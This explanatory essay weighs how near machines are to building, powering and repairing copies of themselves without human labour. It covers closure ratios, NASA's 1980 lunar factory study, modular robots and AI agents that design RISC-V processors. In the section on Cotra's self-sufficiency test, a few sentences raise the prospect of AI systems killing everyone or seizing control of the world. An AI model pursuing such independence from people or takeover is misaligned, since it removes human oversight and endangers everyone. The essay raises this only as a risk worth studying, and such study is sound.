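# Machines That Make Machines: How Close Robotics, Chip Fabrication, Mining and Energy Are to a Closed Loop

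## What would a closed loop of machines making machines include?

A closed loop of machines making machines is a set of machines that together design, build, power and repair copies of themselves without human labour. John von Neumann worked on the logic of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, and in 1980 a NASA summer study sketched a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. Artificial intelligence has since made the idea a practical concern. AI systems run on computer chips, which are made in factories that need equipment, pure materials, metals and electricity. People still do much of the work at each of these stages. If AI systems and robots took over all of it, the industry behind AI could grow without waiting for human workers, and could in principle continue with no humans at all.

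Nobody has built such a loop. How close anyone is to building one depends a good deal on what counts as part of it.

### One chip, traced backwards

An AI chip in a data centre starts as a design, which engineers write in RTL (register-transfer level) code. This code describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle, and software turns it into a layout file (GDSII) that defines the chip's patterns. At tapeout, the designers hand the finished layout over for manufacture. The factory, or fab, then builds the circuit layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, by laying down films of material, printing patterns on them with light (lithography) and etching parts of them away.

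The fab's lithography machines came from other factories, which have their own suppliers. The wafer was made from very pure silicon, which came from mined quartz. Every step used electricity, which adds power plants, transformers and cables, and the mines and smelters that supply their metal. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the physical part of this chain starting from the raw material. Robots would mine high-purity quartz, make wafers from it, turn the wafers into chips with lithography machines, put up buildings to house the chips and build new power sources to run them.

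The production chain from mine to chip forms a loop because making chips also requires chips. Mining equipment, the power grid's control systems and lithography machines all contain them.

The loop would also need robots to carry, connect and unjam things at every stage. Robots have their own supply chain. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* compares a humanoid robot's parts to a car's: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. The loop would therefore need robot factories and more mines to supply them.

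The other is repair, which is easy to forget because it doesn't increase the number of machines. A data centre that never grew would still need something to replace its failed parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of the NASA study, treats machine replication as an engineering problem. Its section on *Feasibility* counts repair, along with production, replication, growth and evolution, as a basic behaviour of such a system. It defines repair as any operation a machine performs on itself that leaves the number of machines, their designed mass and their complexity unchanged. Cotra compares repair to how a living body maintains itself.

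### What closure means

Closure is the share of what a productive system needs that it supplies itself. Freitas and Gilbreath divide the question into matter, energy and information. For an industry on Earth it helps to split matter into materials and parts, and to count labour separately:

- Materials closure: the system extracts and refines every substance that its own machines contain or consume.
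- Parts closure: it makes every component, down to bearings and chips, including the components of the machines that make components.
- Energy closure: it generates enough power, in the right form, and builds its own power sources.
- Information closure: it holds the designs, software and know-how, and it controls its own operations.
- Labour closure: machines do all the handling, fixing and deciding that people do now.

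A system can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. The NASA team planned a development programme that shows the difference between starting from parts and starting from materials. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, later build one from only metal bars, ingots and sheets, and finally from only ores and soil. In the first stage, all the hard work of making the parts is done elsewhere. Once the robot has to start from metal stock, it needs fabrication machines that can also make their own parts.

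The main difficulty of parts closure is that a machine added to make a missing part may itself contain parts the factory can't make. Whether this process ever stops depends on a ratio, which Freitas and Gilbreath state as the average number of new parts needed to make each part. Suppose a factory lacks 1,000 kinds of part, the machines that would make them contain 500 more kinds it lacks, those lead to another 250, and so on. The list ends at 2,000 kinds, but it would never end if every thousand missing kinds added another thousand.

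The world's existing machines, with people running them, make all the world's machines, so the list of what a closed loop needs can be finite. In 1982 the NASA team said it was unknown how small a part of human industry could still support itself. For each item, the team asked whether the system could make it at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough. A loop with one slow chip workshop might make every kind of part it needs, but not make chips fast enough.

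The world economy already has nearly complete materials, parts and energy closure. Without people, it would lose their labour and their unwritten knowledge. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how much losing that knowledge would matter. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks stay. He offers a guess that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much depends on people who know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, replies that companies have a profit motive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could recover it by reading and experiment. Lee's example is still a fair warning against assuming that a complete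 set of machines is enough to run an industry.

### Why 95% closure is not nearly enough

Studies of manufacturing in space, reviewed by Freitas and Gilbreath, estimated that particular production systems could reach 90 to 96% materials closure if they did not have to copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10%, called "vitamin parts", consisted of microelectronics, ball bearings, precision instruments and other items that are light but hard to make. Even this small gap becomes a much bigger problem as the system grows.

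A 100-tonne system that copies itself, and whose copies do the same, grows to 102,400 tonnes after ten doublings, of which 102,300 are new. If 5% of each copy's mass has to come from outside, the first doubling needs 5 tonnes of imports and the tenth needs 2,560. Imports over all ten doublings total 5,115 tonnes, about 51 times the mass of the original system.

| Share imported | Imports, first doubling (tonnes) | Imports, tenth doubling (tonnes) | Total over ten doublings (tonnes) |
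|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5,120 | 10,230 |
| 5% | 5 | 2,560 | 5,115 |
| 1% | 1 | 512 | 1,023 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 51.2 | 102.3 |

In general, total imports over n doublings equal the imported share times the starting mass times (2ⁿ − 1). Better closure reduces the imported share, but imports still grow exponentially, so the outside supplier has to grow as fast as the system it supplies. If it can't, its output limits the system's growth. With imports capped at 5 tonnes a year and a 5% share, the system can add at most 100 tonnes a year, whatever its size. A system that has stopped growing still needs imports to replace worn-out parts. If parts last twenty years on average, 102,400 tonnes of machinery needs 5,120 tonnes of replacements a year, of which 256 tonnes are imported.

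*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) uses a spreadsheet to model a lunar industry. In the model, the mass launched from Earth grew exponentially if the Moon never made its own electronics, or made everything except the chips. Metzger and colleagues concluded that the Moon would need its own lithography machines within a few decades, even though chips weigh very little.

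Mass is a poor guide to a part's importance. In the same model, a 150-kilogram robot contains only 15 kilograms of electronics, but it cannot move without them.

Closing the last few per cent can require processing far more raw material. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. According to *Feasibility*, a ratio between 2 and 14 was enough for over 90% materials closure in all three compositions they tried. Full closure took a ratio of 2,984 for machinery with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used, but only 45 for a design that needed 18 elements. These ratios don't apply to Earth, where ores are far richer than lunar soil. Machines with fewer and more common ingredients are probably still much easier to copy here, though advanced chips are about as far from that description as any manufactured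 product.

### A site with nobody on it

Labour closure is harder to judge from outside than the other kinds, because a building with nobody inside can still depend on many people working remotely. Work is automated if a machine normally does it and people handle the faults and exceptions. It is teleoperated if a person controls the machine from a distance. It is autonomous only if the machine also handles the faults and exceptions, with no person watching or on call.

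The lunar model, for example, uses a robot that Metzger and colleagues call a robonaut for assembly and maintenance. At first, an operator on Earth would do each task in a virtual copy of the site, and the robonaut would imitate the movements on the Moon. This gets around the round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds. The factory would have no people in it, but it would depend on what the paper describes as a growing and expensive workforce of teleoperators on Earth. The largest version of the plan ends with as many as 100,000 robots. If each needed an operator around the clock, in eight-hour shifts, that would be 300,000 jobs. The plan avoids this by moving in steps from teleoperation through supervised autonomy to something close to full autonomy.

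Now suppose the robonaut tightens bolts by itself and a person on Earth takes over when a bolt jams. The work is automated, and each takeover is an intervention, which is any time a person must help, reset, repair or overrule a machine. Each person can look after far more robots than before, but if people stop responding, jammed bolts pile up and the factory eventually stops. The work becomes autonomous when the robot can also deal with jammed bolts.

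The last few human interventions can also take more labour than their number suggests. Cotra and Lee discuss jobs where a robot does 99% of the work and a person does the rest. Lee points out that the person has to be where the work is, so if a loop needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. The loop also needs people to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. It may therefore need a great many people even if it needs very little human work in any one place.

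### How strict a test to set

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, plus the chips, power supply, robots and industry behind them, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". This is the strictest test in current use. A data centre with a warehouse full of spares would fail it, even if it could run for years, because it could not continue indefinitely. A loop that could maintain itself but not expand would also fail. Cotra also requires the AIs to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones run out, so a loop that stopped for good when its best mine was exhausted would not qualify.

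She chose the test because of the danger that AI systems might kill everyone, which would also destroy any systems that could not yet pass it. She also says that AI systems might take control of the world while they still depended on people for physical work, so the test comes too late to serve as an early warning. She thinks AI will more likely than not pass it within ten years, while Lee thinks that is very unlikely even within twenty.

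A loop could pass several weaker tests without being closed. One is that it needs no skilled people. Cotra and Lee describe workers who wear head cameras and earpieces, follow an AI's instructions and need no expertise. Lee expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could speed up physical production, puts the stages in the same order, on the grounds that directing human workers requires only better AI cognition, while a robot factory also requires better robots. Another test is that nobody works on site, but it allows people to do any amount of the work remotely.

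Ranking these two by difficulty would be a mistake, because a factory with no one inside may still depend on specialist engineers in another city, while a mine full of novices taking instructions through earpieces may not need any specialists.

A third option is to name a number of people and ask whether the loop could run with only that many. Cotra suggests a few thousand, working alongside millions of robots. Lee first estimated tens of millions. When Cotra pressed him, he said he didn't know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions, only that thousands was too few. Neither has a calculation behind the figure. A head count can also mislead, because a company may keep people it could do without or rely on one person nobody could replace. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are everywhere, and no one can tell how much the few people still involved matter.

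All of these tests depend on deployment as well as capability. Cotra describes an AI that could build and maintain power plants through robots, in a world where people still do that job. If the people vanished, the AI would have the skill but too few robots, and the grid would already be starting to fail. It might or might not be able to improvise a solution. Cotra is comfortable with her test depending on deployment because she expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

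Lee's counterexample is Starship, a company whose delivery robots carry lunches along pavements. The robots already worked well when he reported on them six years before the debate. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, repair and thin margins slowed their spread.

A lunch robot earns far less than a chip fab, so the delay may not carry over to stages where money is plentiful, but it seems more likely to affect the obscure ones. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that there is less reason to automate the production of many components upstream of a chip. The loop stays open if companies leave even one essential stage to people because automating it doesn't pay.

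## Has any machine yet built a copy of itself?

Machines have copied themselves, but only when people supplied them with nearly finished parts. By 1959 Jacobson, Morowitz and Penrose had published descriptions of simple physical machines that could do this, though only in what Freitas and Gilbreath call highly specialised environments. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials. A machine could fall anywhere between these two cases, so it is useful to ask what parts or materials people supplied to any machine that copies itself.

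The 1980 NASA study gives the example of a row of industrial robots, each complete except for one fuse. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which can then do the same for the next robot. The first robot has reproduced, in a sense, but the factory that made the row did all the difficult work. A machine at the other extreme could copy itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms. Freitas and Gilbreath suggest comparing such cases by the length of the shortest program that can do the copying. They estimate that a factory starting from lunar soil would need at most about 10¹² bits, compared with 10¹⁰ bits in the human genome. Humans need less because the Earth already supplies so much of what they use.

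### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine would have to be organised to copy itself. One objection was that this was impossible. To build a copy, a machine would need a description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

His answer has four components, which Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, sets out with their usual letters:

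- The constructor (A) reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- The copier (B) duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller (C) tells the other two when to work.
- The description (Φ) covers A, B and C, but not itself.

Copying then takes three steps:

1. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the description and builds a new constructor, copier and controller out of the parts around it.
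2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

If Φ(X) means "the description of X", the process begins with one A + B + C + Φ(A + B + C) and ends with two.

There is no infinite regress, because the description doesn't have to describe itself. The copier duplicates it as a string of marks, without interpreting it, just as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. The machine has to both carry out the description and copy it, because carrying it out builds the new machine, and the copy gives that machine the instructions it needs to reproduce. Living cells have a similar division of labour. Lano matches the constructor to ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to make proteins, and the copier to RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies those instructions.

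A machine could also copy itself without a stored description. Richard Laing, who worked on the NASA study, showed that it could build a small analyser that moves over it and reports the type and position of every part. The machine would then build a duplicate from the report. Freitas and Gilbreath thought stored instructions were simpler. A machine that copies whatever it finds will also copy its own worn bearings. Inspection would be more useful for repair, since a machine could compare its present state with its original design.

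Von Neumann first imagined a robot in a "sea" of spare parts. The robot picks up a part and checks it against the instructions on its tape. If the part is right, the robot joins it to the parts already assembled, and if not, throws it back. He never worked this version out formally. His rigorous proof uses an abstract grid in which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, a self-copying pattern on this grid might need at least 100,000 squares.

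The proof refutes the old claim that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, but it is much less useful for engineering. The grid contains no ore to refine, and "building" on it means changing squares that are already there. The robot in the sea doesn't have to make its parts. Lano's computer simulation of the scheme has the same limitation. Its machines are built from an essentially unlimited supply of five types of block, including blocks that glue and blocks that push, which are already motors.

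### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA study grew out of a 1979 workshop, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). A group there considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon from a 100-ton starting payload. They estimated that it would take 6,000 years with machinery that didn't copy itself, but less than 20 with machinery that did. The leaders of the study, held the next summer, still wanted to avoid full self-replication because they thought it was too controversial. In the third week, NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, insisted that somebody look at it, and four participants broke away to do so.

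They designed a 100-tonne "seed" that would land on the Moon and unpack itself into a circular factory 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor. Mining robots would dig up soil in a ring around the site and bring it to a chemical plant, which would use hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements. Other machines would cast and laser-cut parts and assemble them, under a roof of solar cells. Metzger and colleagues list 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of mobile assembly and repair robots, which leaves almost 80 tonnes for the rest, including the chemical plant, the workshops, the computers and the solar roof.

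These numbers are tentative. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the seed's 100-tonne mass and one-year copying time were trial values, and that the mass was chosen partly because four Apollo missions could have landed about that much. Their estimate of the seed's power needs ranges from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. They also project an output of more than 4 billion tons a year after 18 years, but this assumes the one-year copying time and an ideal arrangement in which every machine helps to build the next.

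One requirement, storing the seed's description, has become easy to meet since then. Freitas and Zachary estimated that the description would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

The team's claim of more than 90% materials closure rests on the ratio of soil processed to machinery made, which it worked out separately for each chemical element:

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers. Suppose an element makes up 1% of the machinery and 0.1% of the soil, and the plant recovers half of it. Then R is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.001), or 20. A factory that processes only 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery gets half of what it needs, and has to import the other half, equal to 0.5% of the machinery's mass. Adding up what it does get, element by element, gives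 the closure of the whole factory.

This calculation covers only the supply of chemical elements and leaves out manufacturing. A chip is mostly silicon, which is abundant in lunar soil, so nearly all of a chip's mass could count as closed even if the factory had no way of making one. The proposed factory does include workshops that make electronic parts, but Freitas and Zachary accept that a few per cent of the mass might come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are difficult to manufacture.

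Frosch said in 1979 that the technology already existed and that development would take "a decade or so". NASA's new leadership chose not to fund the plan, so his forecast never had a proper test. The forecast is still a reason to be careful with similar ones, because nearly half a century of progress in robotics, and even more in computing, has not produced such a factory as a by-product.

### Starting with a worse machine

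Metzger and colleagues avoid the hardest part of the NASA design by not requiring the first machines to copy themselves. Their plan starts with about 7.7 tonnes of equipment: five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together the printers would make 4 kilograms of parts an hour. The first products would be worse than the machines that made them, because early lunar metal would be poor and parts would have to be thicker to compensate. Later generations would improve and need fewer kinds of imports.

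| Generation | Electronics | Control | Mass compared with Earth-built equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrives complete from Earth | Teleoperated | 1 |
| 2 and 2.5 | Imports electronics boxes; 2.5 adds crude components | Teleoperated | 2.5 times |
| 3 | Makes circuit boards and simple components, imports chips | Teleoperated, with trials of autonomy | 1.5 times |
| 4 | Builds lithography machines with imported chips inside | Closely supervised, some teleoperation | 1 |
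| 5 | Makes its own chips | Loosely supervised | 1 |
| 6 | Makes everything | Nearly autonomous | 1 |

In the cheapest version, rockets land 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years, and the industry grows to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In a faster version, rockets land 41 tonnes and the final mass is 40,000 tonnes.

The plan puts the work in a sensible order. Simple, heavy things come first, and Earth supplies the chips until the Moon can make them. The Moon's chips would also have fewer transistors than Earth's, which should make the last steps much easier. But the model is a spreadsheet, and closure is one of its inputs. Metzger and colleagues set targets for the share of electronics made on the Moon, rising from 90% in the third generation to 95%, 99% and finally 100%. If the machines miss a target, the plan is to slow the growth down. The spreadsheet can show how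 much mass the Moon would need from Earth if it had chip factories, but not whether robots could build one. For that, Metzger and colleagues rely on robots improving for another couple of decades, until they can build lithography machines as easily as people do.

Printing speed is another problem. The main growth scenarios assume that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms an hour, but the commercial machines of the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At the lower speed, a generation could take as long as ten years to make the next one. A 300-kilogram printer making 0.1 kilograms an hour would take 3,000 hours, or about four months without a break, just to print its own mass. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting the metal parts in them, which seems right, but it adds another process that the machines have to carry out and copy.

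### What people have built

The best-known working example is a robot made of a few identical cubes, which Victor Zykov and colleagues described in 2005. It picked up more cubes and stacked them into a true copy of itself. The robot made none of the copy's parts, because people supplied the cubes, each with a motor and electronics already inside.

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer project that began in the same decade, takes the opposite approach. A RepRap printer makes many of the plastic parts for another RepRap, but a person buys the motors, electronics, metal rods and screws and assembles the machine. Counting the parts that the printer makes can overstate how close it comes to copying itself, since a plastic bracket counts for as much as a motor.

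So the cube robot could only assemble ready-made parts, while the printer makes a few parts but can't put them together. A machine that did both would be a step forward, but it would still need motors and chips made elsewhere.

A more recent project at Columbia University is also about assembly. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that grow by absorbing modules. Each module, called a Truss Link, is a bar that can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnetic connector at each end. It contains two bought-in motors, a microcontroller and batteries, and its materials cost more than $200.

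The main experiment used seven links. Three of them joined into a triangle and three into a star, and the two shapes combined. The resulting robot crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base). It then picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it over 66.5% faster down a slope. In another test, a robot made a simple repair by dropping a link that the experimenters treated as dead and replacing it with one it had found.

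A person controlled all of this from a keyboard, sending commands to single links or starting pre-programmed movements. The operator tried 37 times to fold the tetrahedron while the team adjusted the ledge, the carpet and an obstacle, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes, and no tetrahedron formed. They argue that links acting at random could still grow eventually. That may be true, but a practised operator's success is very weak evidence of how long it would take.

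In the test that came closest to reproduction, a seven-link robot reached down through a slot and lifted six other links until they could close into a tetrahedron. Three of the last ten attempts worked, and even in those the new robot had one link fewer than its helper.

### Ore, motors and chips

These machines show that a robot can assemble another working robot from modules that already contain its motors and electronics, and can replace a module that fails. The principle of self-copying seems to hold in hardware as well as in theory. An optimist could add that the remaining capabilities can be developed in stages, as in the NASA team's programme, which according to Freitas and Merkle would have begun with circuit cards and ready-made joints.

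The module robots are still at the beginning of that plan, and the later stages will probably be much harder, partly because they involve more steps. If a robot fits each part correctly 99.9% of the time and never checks its work, it will finish a 10-part machine without a mistake 99% of the time. That falls to 37% for a machine with 1,000 parts and to less than 0.01% for one with 10,000. A robot that builds from small parts therefore has to notice and correct its own errors. The person at the keyboard did this for the Columbia robots.

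The other reason is that making parts is different work from joining them. Getting metal from ore takes heat, chemicals and a way of dealing with waste. A motor needs wire, magnets and bearings that fit closely enough to turn for years. Making a chip takes lithography and very pure materials. Snapping modules together involves none of this, so doing it faster or with more modules would not be evidence that machines can make the parts.

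*Are self replicating machines feasible* reports preliminary attempts to 3D-print the missing parts, electronics and actuators (motors and other devices that produce movement), while limiting the materials to types available on the Moon. It concludes that physical self-replicating machines are "within reach". A good test would be whether a printer could run on motors and electronics made by another printer of the same design.

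No factory has yet had robots make other robots, including the motors and chips, without human supervisors. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote more broadly that factories where robots construct other robots "have never existed in the real world". That is too strong if it means robots play no part in making robots. Freitas and Zachary had already reported a Japanese company's plan for a plant where robots would do most of that work, with 100 people supervising.

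## How much chip and robot design can AI do alone?

Design should be the easiest stage of the loop to run without people, because almost all of it happens on computers and an AI system can use the same software as an engineer. AI agents, which are language models that run software tools and act on the results, have already taken small processors from a written description to a finished layout within hours. They are much less reliable at checking that a design is correct, and checking often takes more than half of a chip's design budget.

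### From specification to tapeout

A chip starts as a specification of what it has to do, how fast it must run, and how much power and area it can use. Engineers choose an overall structure and write the RTL code. Verification means checking that this code meets the specification. To do this, engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulation of the chip and compares the outputs with the correct ones.

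Physical design comes next. Synthesis software turns the RTL into a list of logic gates and their connections. Placement gives each gate a position, and routing draws the wires. These programs need a process design kit, a set of files describing the gates and layout rules of a particular manufacturing process.

A laid-out chip may still be too slow. Signals have to get from one storage element to the next within a clock cycle, which lasts 676 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at 1.48 GHz. If the slowest path takes 700 picoseconds, the chip won't work at that speed. Larger gates sometimes fix the problem, but engineers may have to rewrite the RTL, verify it again and redo the layout. Repeating this until every path is fast enough is called timing closure. After final checks on the layout, the design is ready for tapeout.

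Software automated much of chip design long before language models. Engineers stopped placing most gates by hand decades ago, and OpenROAD, a free set of tools, can turn RTL into GDSII without human intervention. People still wrote the specification, RTL and tests, chose the tools' settings, and decided what to change when a result fell short. When an agent produces a layout, it mostly runs this older software. The new part is that the agent also does the jobs around the software.

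### AlphaChip and its critics

Placement was also the subject of the best-known dispute about AI in chip design. In 2020 Google researchers introduced a system, later named AlphaChip, that used reinforcement learning to position a chip's large blocks. It placed them one at a time, received a score for the resulting layout, and learned to score higher. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes its layouts as superhuman.

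Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, disagreed. In 2023 they reported that their reconstruction of the method was often no better than a commercial tool or simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s. Goldie and colleagues replied that the critics hadn't run the published method. They said the critics had skipped pre-training (in which the system learns from earlier chips), used a twentieth as many experience-collecting processes and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on chips unlike modern ones.

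If that is right, the critics' results are weak evidence about the full method, and they don't settle whether AlphaChip beats the best older tools given the same computing time. Goldie and colleagues point out that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used AlphaChip in its production chips and that other chipmakers have extended it. That shows the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that AlphaChip is the best tool available. The dispute matters less for a closed loop than its fame suggests, because software already did most of the placement before AlphaChip.

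### A processor in twelve hours

Language-model agents are a bigger change because they can write the RTL and the tests too. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent system of the same name built by their start-up, Verkor. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* explains that the system is a harness, software that organises the work of existing language models.

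The team gave the agent a 219-word technical specification for VerCore, a processor core that would run RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. It called for a five-stage pipeline (one that handles each instruction in five steps), defined the connections to memory, set a target clock speed of 1.6 GHz and allowed an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The agent also had Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

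The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and then built each module and a testbench for it. Once the modules passed, it ran test programs on the whole core and compared the results with Spike's. In one failed test, the core jumped to a new place in the program but still ran an instruction it should have skipped. The agent found the cause by tracing the wrong value back through the recorded signals.

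Once the programs ran correctly, the agent read the timing reports and rewrote the RTL to make the core faster. It laid out versions that lost either one or two cycles at each branch, and found that the one-cycle version could be fast enough. The whole process took 12 hours. The best version ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare that to an Intel Celeron laptop chip from 2011.

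These figures all come from simulation. The layout uses ASAP7, an academic process kit from Arizona State University and Arm that imitates a 7-nanometre process. No fab makes chips to its rules, so manufacturing the chip would require redoing the layout for a real process, which would change the speed.

The design is also simple. It has no caches (small, fast memories on the chip) and runs its instructions strictly in order, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*. The team did not publish VerCore's cost. The same article gives it as "many tens of billions of tokens" (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes), but the paper uses that phrase to describe how much work the system has to sustain in chip design generally.

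Tom's Hardware also reports the researchers' estimate that five to ten experts would still have to guide the system to a production-ready chip. The paper gives no such number and says only that experienced human architects will remain "critical". The mistakes it describes explain why. The models sometimes treated RTL like ordinary software that runs line by line, and in one case the agent assumed that fewer lines of code would make a faster circuit. The agent also tried to restructure the pipeline when there was a simpler fix, and it sometimes produced a much worse processor when the team left out the limit on cycles per instruction.

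### The same result for about ten dollars

Verkor sells chip-design AI, so a repeat by an outsider is useful. *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, by the independent researcher Hsu, reports four runs on one desktop computer with publicly available Claude models. For each run, Hsu wrote a specification of 50 to 100 lines and did nothing else until the run finished.

Two of the runs produced new RISC-V processors. The other two moved the second processor to ASAP7, where it reached 1.50 GHz on the first attempt. The last run had a higher target speed and missed it, but showed that the same design could run at 1.55 GHz. All four layouts passed 40 standard tests. Together the runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes and cost $9.80 in tokens at list prices.

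The price is probably too low. The logs record about 2,500 output tokens for the run that produced a 742-line processor, which is just over three tokens per line and hardly enough to write the code. But even if the true output was a hundred times larger in every run, the price would rise by only about $18.

Hsu's task was easier than Verkor's because his processor has no hardware multiplier and his agent adapted an existing configuration for laying out a RISC-V core on ASAP7. He also did each run only once. In an earlier series of ten runs, the agents made an average of 2.8 RTL bugs per run. Every run ended with a layout that broke no design rules, but such a layout can still give wrong answers.

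### Has anyone manufactured an agent's processor?

By July 2026, Embedder and Verkor (2026) had announced that VerCore was running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. Verkor had not manufactured VerCore as a chip of its own. The press release mentions "real silicon", which appears to mean the FPGA. The 1.48 GHz figure still comes from simulation.

An older AI-designed processor has already been built. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a method that learned the processor's logic from examples of inputs and correct outputs in less than five hours, while the comparable human design took about 5,000 hours of work. The processor ran Linux about as fast as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s. Halfacree, in *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design*, reports that the Chinese team sent the design for fabrication and tested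 the chip in a small computer. Tom's Hardware is therefore wrong to say that no AI-designed chip exists in silicon.

That method didn't use a language model. Language-model agents have contributed parts of real chips, including the ring of input and output circuits around the edge of a 28-nanometre design. But neither Verkor nor Hsu reports a manufactured processor that an agent designed from specification to layout.

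### Larger designs and harder tests

One doubt about VerCore is that the models may have seen many free RISC-V designs during training. Verkor's next system partly addresses this. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes VerTQ, an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the memory a language model uses while it writes. Google had announced TurboQuant less than two months earlier, and the team knew of no existing hardware for it.

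The agent worked on VerTQ for 80 hours, and its tokens cost 12 times as much as those used for VerCore. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and fits on a large FPGA at 125 MHz. It is much more impressive than a small processor, although the team supplied a working software version to check it against. The team had too few servers to test it fully. The only complete simulation of a language model used a context of 64 tokens, while real use can involve many thousands.

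These are demonstrations by a company that chose which designs to publish. *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic test, run that July. The researchers gave agents the finished RTL of PicoRV32, an existing small processor, and had them turn it into a layout with commercial tools. The agents had to synthesise the circuit, place and route it, and then make the late corrections that engineers call change orders. The test compared four models and three types of agent, with two timing targets.

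Specialised instructions helped the agents understand individual steps but did not make them finish the whole flow reliably. Many failures in physical design came from small mismatches between the agents' scripts and the tools those scripts control. A command that works in one version or mode of a tool may fail in another. Among agents that got about equally far, design quality relative to the time and money spent differed by a factor of up to 141.

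This result looks worse than Hsu's, even though Deng's agents didn't have to write the processor. The tools may explain part of the difference. Hsu's agents used open-source software and a public template, which language models have probably seen often, while less public material explains how to run commercial tools. Hsu also did only one run of each kind. A company has to get past every one of the tool mismatches to tape out a real chip, but they seem fixable, and Deng and colleagues recommend more structured interfaces between agents and tools.

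Benchmark scores can overstate how much chip design an agent can do. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) has 353 physical-design problems, but only 10 require the complete flow, and 90 are questions about concepts. If every problem counted equally, an agent could fail all ten full designs and still score 97%. *TicTacBench* (2026) tests one step more strictly. Its 30 tasks are designs that miss their timing targets, which the agent has to fix by editing the RTL. The evaluators then check that the circuit's behaviour hasn't changed and redo the layout from scratch, so an agent can't pass by breaking the circuit or by relying on an early estimate that turns out to be wrong once the wires are in place.

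### Why checking costs more than writing

Krishna and colleagues say that verification often accounts for more than half the cost of designing a chip. This is mainly because a circuit has to work for far more inputs than anyone can test. A unit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a billion pairs per second would take 585 years. Verkor's agent tested its own 32-bit adder on 918,000 cases, or about one in every 20 trillion possible pairs.

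An adder is also easy to check because its output depends only on its current inputs. A processor's behaviour depends on what it did before as well, so some bugs appear only after a particular sequence of events. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a circuit has some property in every case, but it quickly becomes impractical as designs grow. Engineers therefore look for the tests most likely to expose a mistake.

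Checking a design also requires knowing the right answer. VerCore's agent could compare its work with Spike, but a new kind of chip may have no trusted reference. If an agent misreads the specification and then writes both the circuit and the test, both can contain the same error, and the test won't catch it.

In *DVBench*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do the whole verification job on 95 designs, the largest with 22,722 lines of code. For each design, an agent received the specification and had to list the features to check, plan the tests and write a complete testbench, including its own model of the correct behaviour. The agent could run the design but couldn't see its code, which human verification engineers often can see.

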